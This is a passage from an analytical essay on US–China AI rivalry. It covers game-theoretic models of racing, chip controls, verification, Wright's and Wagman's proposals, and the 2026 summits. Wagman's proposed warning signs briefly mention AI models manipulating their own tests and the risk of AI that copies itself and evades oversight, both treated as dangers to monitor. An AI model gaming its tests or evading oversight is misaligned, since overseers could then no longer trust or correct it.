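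In the worked example, the threat of sabotage reduces a country's expected gain from racing alone. If the threat lowers the lone racer's payoff of 4 by more than 1, each country does better to hold back when the other does, even if AI poses no shared danger. So if the deterrent worked, it could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt without a treaty.

In *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*, Wright doubts that deterrence by threat of sabotage would work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but countries may interpret moves in an AI race very differently. Each would have to know which of its actions the other found threatening enough to justify sabotage. This takes what Wright calls cognitive empathy, an understanding of how the other side sees things, and he thinks the United States has historically been very bad at it. In his interview with Rozenshtein, he also said that the combined competition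 between laboratories, companies and nations could get out of control.

Wright's main example is the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Factories in Taiwan make the most advanced AI chips, and a war would probably disable them. When China could buy those chips, it had a reason to keep the factories safe. Wright argues that China has less to lose from an invasion now that it can buy them only on the black market. If the United States also seemed close to AGI, China might even want to destroy the factories.

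Anthropic treats the same restrictions as the basis of the American lead. Testifying to the Senate for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China catch up. In *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028*, Anthropic (2026) says the main task is to avoid squandering this advantage.

Both sides could be right about the chip controls, which may lengthen the safety buffer and also make a conflict over Taiwan more likely. Wright's mechanism is plausible, but he doesn't estimate how much it raises the chance of war, and China has many other reasons to invade or not to invade. Still, anyone who counts the extra months in favor of the controls should also weigh the added risk of war.

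### A treaty that a hawk could support

Jeremie Harris's route to a treaty with China requires much less optimism about China than Wright's does. It also weakens the case for relying on a lead in hacking tools. If Harris is right that nobody can stop China from getting around the safeguards on American models, China can use the tools too. Withholding the models would protect the tools but give up some of the lead.

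Wright hopes the argument will win over other hawks. It shows that a country can want mutual restraint purely for its own protection. But China would also have to want mutual restraint, and whether it does will depend on the terms.

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place. Suppose, in the worked example, that such a deal is worth only 1 to China instead of 3. When x is 2, China would get 2 by racing alone, so it would race even if it were certain that the United States would hold back. China would prefer to keep the deal only if x, the shared danger, exceeded 3. Goldstein and Salib suggest threatening to throttle China's AI progress unless it agrees to mutual limits. That would make racing less attractive to China, but it is also the kind of threat that Wright thinks Americans tend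 to misjudge.

It isn't clear whether a large lead makes a deal easier. An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is, because when the countries are level, each has a substantial chance of losing, and the loser might be dominated forever. *IAEA Solution* examines a bargain in which the leader shares some technology in return for restraint on the most dangerous kinds. The size of the gap is critical to that bargain, and sometimes it must be neither too small nor too large. A lead that gives a country useful time to work on safety could therefore be the wrong size for a bargain.

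### What evidence would show which game it is

The fact that the countries are racing doesn't show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because mutual racing is an equilibrium in both. It would be more useful to know how large the shared danger is. The Hugging Face incident shows that a swarm of agents can attack targets nobody chose, but it caused too little harm for us to learn much about the danger's size. Researchers could learn more by tracking whether such incidents become more or less severe as models improve, and whether they harm countries that had no part in building the models.

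The value of winning alone matters just as much. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects expert views on whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands. A change in the nuclear balance would make winning alone much more valuable. If winning alone were worth 8 in the worked example, x would have to exceed 5 before the game became a stag hunt. Putting destructive power into more hands would mostly increase the danger to both countries. Bauschard suggests practical tests of whether an advantage is decisive, such as whether it works outside a benchmark, overcomes the other side's countermeasures and lasts beyond the next model release.

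Governments also act on the danger they perceive, which may differ from the real danger. Speeches are weak evidence of what governments perceive, since leaders have reasons to exaggerate both their fears and their confidence. Decisions that require a sacrifice are better evidence, such as a government holding back a valuable model because it might be dangerous.

The most direct test would be to offer equal limits with reliable inspections. A government that saw the race as a stag hunt should accept, while one that saw it as Deadlock should refuse. A government in a prisoner's dilemma might sign and then look for ways to cheat. If China refused a deal that kept it in second place, the refusal would reveal very little, because China might still accept a fairer one. Lifland's proposed pause would be another test, but its early results would be hard to interpret. If China kept racing for the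 first few months, the reason might be that it preferred a race or that it doubted the pause would last.

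## Whether an AI agreement needs better US–China relations

Equal limits on AI would reassure the United States and China only if each could check that the other was complying. People who want such an agreement disagree about how well the two countries would have to get along for it to work. Wright thinks they need a much closer relationship than they have now. Others, including Shlomit Wagman, who spent years working against terrorist financing, think governments that distrust each other can still keep an agreement if its terms are narrow and cheating is likely to be detected.

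Wright concedes that agreements don't strictly require better relations, because the United States made arms control deals with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. But he doubts that such "surgical collaboration" will be enough as AI advances.

### Why AI is hard to inspect

Verification, or checking that the other parties to an agreement are keeping it, was comparatively easy for nuclear weapons. Satellites could photograph missile silos, and distant instruments could detect nuclear tests. But a data center training a dangerous model looks much like one answering customers' questions, so inspectors would have to find out what the chips were computing. When Nathan Labenz raised this problem with Wright on The Cognitive Revolution, he mentioned proposals for chips that would report their location, or whether they are training a model or running a finished one. He thought these ideas still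 needed serious technical work.

Inspectors who learn enough about an AI model to check it may also learn enough to copy it. According to Chatham House, a British research institute, China cannot accept rules that give outsiders access to confidential training processes or model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. The institute also says that the United States prefers to shield its AI industry from regulation, and that enforceable agreements are politically untenable for both countries at present. Its view of the United States looks dated, since the Trump administration has kept powerful models off the market. But China's objection to outside access is an obstacle to any agreement, however friendly the two countries become.

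The rules would also need constant revision. A limit on missiles can stay the same for years, but a limit on the computing power used in training could become useless within months if researchers learned to get the same results with fewer chips. Governments would have to keep renegotiating, and a quarrel over Taiwan or tariffs could stall any round. This is Wright's best argument for improving the relationship as a whole, but it shows only that the two governments must be able to keep talking during their quarrels, which is less than the deep economic, cultural and scientific engagement he wants.

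### Cognitive empathy

Wright's first remedy is cognitive empathy, which means understanding China's perspective without necessarily sharing its feelings or approving of what it does. He thinks people misread their adversaries in predictable ways. One is what psychologists call the attribution error, the tendency to explain what other people do by their character and overlook their circumstances. With rivals, people tend to attribute hostile acts to character and friendly ones to tactics or pressure. Once Americans think of China as an adversary, they find it hard to see anything it does as a sign of good faith.

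Defensive moves can also look offensive to the other side. American officials describe the chip controls and the defense of Taiwan as protection against what China might do. Wright says that people in China widely believe the goal is simply to keep their country down. If China responds with a defensive measure, Americans may see it as aggression and respond too. He cites the years before the First World War as the famous example of this spiral.

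Wright also blames the news each country's public gets. He told Labenz that a Boeing plane built for China's leader turned out to be full of American listening devices, a story he believes but hasn't fully confirmed. Labenz had never heard it, but Wright thinks everyone in China has.

Understanding how another country sees a situation helps predict what it will do. When the United States occupied Iraq, Wright says, Americans didn't consider that Iran would see the troops next door as a threat to its existence. Understanding this would have made it easier to foresee that Iran would encourage attacks on American soldiers, though it would not have justified Iran's doing so.

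People who favor narrow deals need cognitive empathy too. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, notes that a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China. She concludes that the hard part is persuading Chinese officials that AI safety is not another name for holding their country back. A negotiator could act on this even if wider relations did not improve.

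### Organic transparency and leaving other governments alone

Wright's second remedy is organic transparency, his term for what countries learn about each other informally through trade, science, travel and culture. When American and Chinese business people, scientists and performers have drinks together, each country learns a little more about what is going on in the other. He points out that during the Cold War, Americans were fairly sure that France and Britain were not secretly plotting against them, partly because the countries were so deeply engaged with one another. He hopes that the United States and China can slowly stop thinking of each other as adversaries, even if they remain competitors.

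France and Britain were also American allies, so it is hard to tell how much of the confidence came from contact. Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other before 1914, but this did not stop the spiral Wright describes.

His third remedy is for the United States to stop trying to remake other governments. It would give up wars of regime change and sanctions meant to improve human rights, and return to what he sees as the spirit of the UN Charter, which focuses on cross-border aggression. If the Chinese government felt less threatened by American intentions, it would have less reason to treat limits on AI as a trap. Wright also thinks American lectures have lost their force. When a former ambassador suggested that President Trump should have complained about China's treatment of the Philippines, Wright thought Chinese officials would laugh, given the American invasion of Venezuela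 and blockade of Cuba.

### Agreements between adversaries

The main precedent for agreement without trust is Cold War arms control. In May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed limits on missiles while the United States was fighting a Soviet-armed enemy in Vietnam. Neither country had to take the other's word, because each relied mostly on its own satellites to watch the other, and they agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites.

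But the history also gives Wright some support. The 1972 limits came during détente, a deliberate easing of tensions. The two countries signed the next major treaty in 1979, a few months before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Senate never ratified it. Inspectors got regular access to missile sites only after a 1987 treaty, when Mikhail Gorbachev was opening up the Soviet Union. If an AI agreement requires inspectors inside data centers, the 1987 treaty is a closer precedent than the 1972 limits.

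In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) argues that nuclear arms control is the wrong model. She points out that governments ran the nuclear programs at identifiable sites, while private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure around the world. Wright draws much the same contrast to argue for deeper engagement, but Wagman uses it to argue for a different kind of enforcement. Her model is the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Experts would review how well countries and companies met agreed AI standards. Those that complied would gain market access and cooperation, and those that didn't would face rising costs. She thinks a deal between the United States and China is essential but would need the backing of a broader coalition such as the G20.

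In her September essay, Wagman proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models getting better at manipulating their own tests, or an unusual jump in chip use. If the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, the countries would slow or pause specified kinds of development. They would not have to negotiate a permanent limit on its pace. Wagman doesn't expect them to settle their differences over surveillance, censorship or military AI soon, but neither gains from losing control of an AI that can copy itself, evade oversight or help cause a biological disaster.

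Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences severe enough that complying is the rational choice. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that secretly cheating is worth 10 to a country and that it has a 40 percent chance of getting caught. If the cheater keeps its gain even when caught, the penalty must exceed 25 for cheating to be a loss on average. With an 80 percent chance of getting caught, the penalty only needs to exceed 12.5, so better verification can make up for weaker punishment.

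Penalties are less reassuring if a secret breakthrough would bring lasting dominance, since any penalty might be too small or come too late. Financial pressure also works best on countries that depend on other countries' banks and markets. It is unclear who could impose a heavy enough penalty on the United States or China, apart from each other.

Other proposals that assume distrust vary greatly in ambition. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, suggests requiring companies to report serious safety incidents within about 72 hours. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China lead a group of countries in limiting both the size of training runs and dangerous kinds of research. Verification is central to their plan because the parties don't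 trust each other.

Thorbecke would also keep safety talks separate from the economic contest, so that neither government can trade a promise about catastrophic risk for lower tariffs or better chips. She wants each side to see what the other fears about AI and what it is doing in response. There is some reason to think China would take part for its own protection. Thorbecke cites figures from the research group Concordia AI showing that monthly Chinese output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by roughly 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results alongside any release in the past year.

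An AI agreement would be hard to separate completely from the wider US–China relationship, because both involve chips. The United States restricts chip exports partly to keep dangerous capabilities from China, and China regards the restrictions as economic containment. Negotiators could leave tariffs out of a safety agreement much more easily than computing power.

### What engagement would cost

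Closer scientific and commercial ties could give China some of the knowledge that the United States is trying to withhold. Wright admits that economic engagement can have bad side effects, especially if it happens too fast, but he didn't discuss them with Labenz. Musical tours and student exchanges in subjects unrelated to AI would give away very little. Contact between AI researchers would be riskier and is also the most likely to reveal something useful about AI.

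Even that contact probably wouldn't expose a secret training run, since a government could keep the people working on it away from foreigners. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built an enormous weapons program after signing it. Western governments learned much about the program's scale from a scientist who defected in 1989. This shows how much a determined government can hide, though it isn't a fair test of Wright's idea, because Soviet scientists had far less contact with the West than he wants for Chinese ones.

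Informal openness has sometimes made secret work easier to detect. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he inferred that they were working on a bomb. The change was noticeable because physicists had been publishing freely. If AI researchers suddenly stopped attending conferences, that might be a similar clue, though leading companies already keep much of their work secret. Organic transparency could help a country decide where to look more closely, but it could not prove that a rival was keeping an agreement. Wright calls it only an "informal supplement" to formal agreements.

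Unofficial meetings of experts offer some of the same benefit at less risk. Thorbecke counts a dozen such discussions between Chinese and Western groups since 2023. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends bringing in more scientists and technical specialists and giving American national laboratories a key role.

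Wright's third remedy is hardest to accept for people concerned about human rights in China. He replies that sanctions "basically never work" and often hurt the people they are supposed to help, as he thinks decades of sanctions have done in Cuba. This is too sweeping, since many historians think sanctions helped end apartheid in South Africa. He is more convincing when he says a policy should do some good abroad and not just satisfy voters at home. He grants that Xi Jinping has become more authoritarian than earlier Chinese leaders and that China has sometimes been belligerent in its region.

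He also argues that a reckless race could endanger freedom in the United States, because disorder makes an authoritarian takeover more likely. That is a reason to avoid the race, but it doesn't show that Americans must stop criticizing China to do so. Wagman's approach would let the two governments keep arguing about censorship and surveillance while they cooperated against a shared danger.

### What the 2026 summits produced

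US and Chinese leaders met three times in 2026 before December, and AI came up each time. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that, at the Beijing summit in May, the governments were planning a protocol to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. The same report quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that keeping the American lead was "of utmost importance." The two countries also agreed to resume official talks on AI safety after a two-year halt. This mostly supports the case for narrow deals, because the governments recognized a shared threat from non-state groups while openly competing with each other. Former American officials also defended the talks on grounds of national interest, saying that they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed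 US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

The two governments held the first meeting of the resumed dialogue in September, as part of a round of trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the Washington summit that followed, they formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two sides, which describe an exchange of views and set no limits on AI. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi had called for keeping AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs.

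The September results fit Wright's view slightly better. The AI talks grew out of a broader effort to repair economic relations, and the governments held them inside the trade negotiations, which was the opposite of what Thorbecke had recommended. But an incident channel is the sort of limited tool that adversaries can use. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis.

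Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements a week later still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Without those details, the channel is little more than a promise to communicate.

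Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That same week, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers overseas. The leaders could therefore agree on a principle during a new technology dispute, which again favors the narrow approach. But they gave up little by agreeing to it, and Bessent's account didn't include a way to verify compliance.

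Relations between Trump and Xi were warm. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that they hugged and that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." Their personal rapport is a much more fragile basis for cooperation than the one Wright has in mind, because it depends on both men staying in office and on good terms.

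It is unclear whether the dialogue met again in November as planned. On November 24, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the talks should cover next, still described the meeting as scheduled for that month.

A harder test may come soon, because the trade truce expires on January 10, 2027. If the truce collapsed and the incident channel kept working, Wright would have to accept that some safety cooperation can survive a bad relationship. If both collapsed, he could argue that narrow cooperation was too fragile, and Thorbecke could argue that the governments should have kept the channel out of the trade talks.
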